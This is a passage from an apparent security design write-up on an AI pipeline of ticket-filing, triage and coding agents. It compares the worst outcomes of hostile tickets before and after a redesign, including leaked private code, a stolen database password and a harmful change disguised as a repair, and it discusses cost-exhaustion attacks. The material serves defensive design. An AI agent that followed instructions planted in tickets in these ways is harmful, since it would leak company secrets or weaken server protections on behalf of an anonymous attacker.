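After these changes, neither agent can send data out without an employee's involvement, except for the few bits in a label. This closes all six of the original pipeline's routes for data theft. The changes also alter the worst outcomes a hostile ticket can cause.

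| Part | Worst completed effect before | Worst completed effect after |
|---|---|---|
| Filing model | A hostile message in a ticket that looks like the company's own | The same message, marked as coming from the public form |
| Triage agent | Private code on a public page | The wrong label on the visitor's own ticket |
| Coding agent | The database password in a stranger's hands | A harmful change waiting for an engineer's approval |

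The visitor can still waste the company's money by submitting tickets that keep the agents busy all night. A daily limit on repairs would cap the bill, but he could then use up the limit and delay honest customers' repairs.

The attacker can also ask for something harmful that looks like a repair, such as removing the export size limit that protects the server. The coding agent may write a tidy change that removes the limit and passes every test. The new pipeline should therefore show the engineer the attacker's message and its source beside the changed lines, so that she can see that only an anonymous visitor asked for the change.
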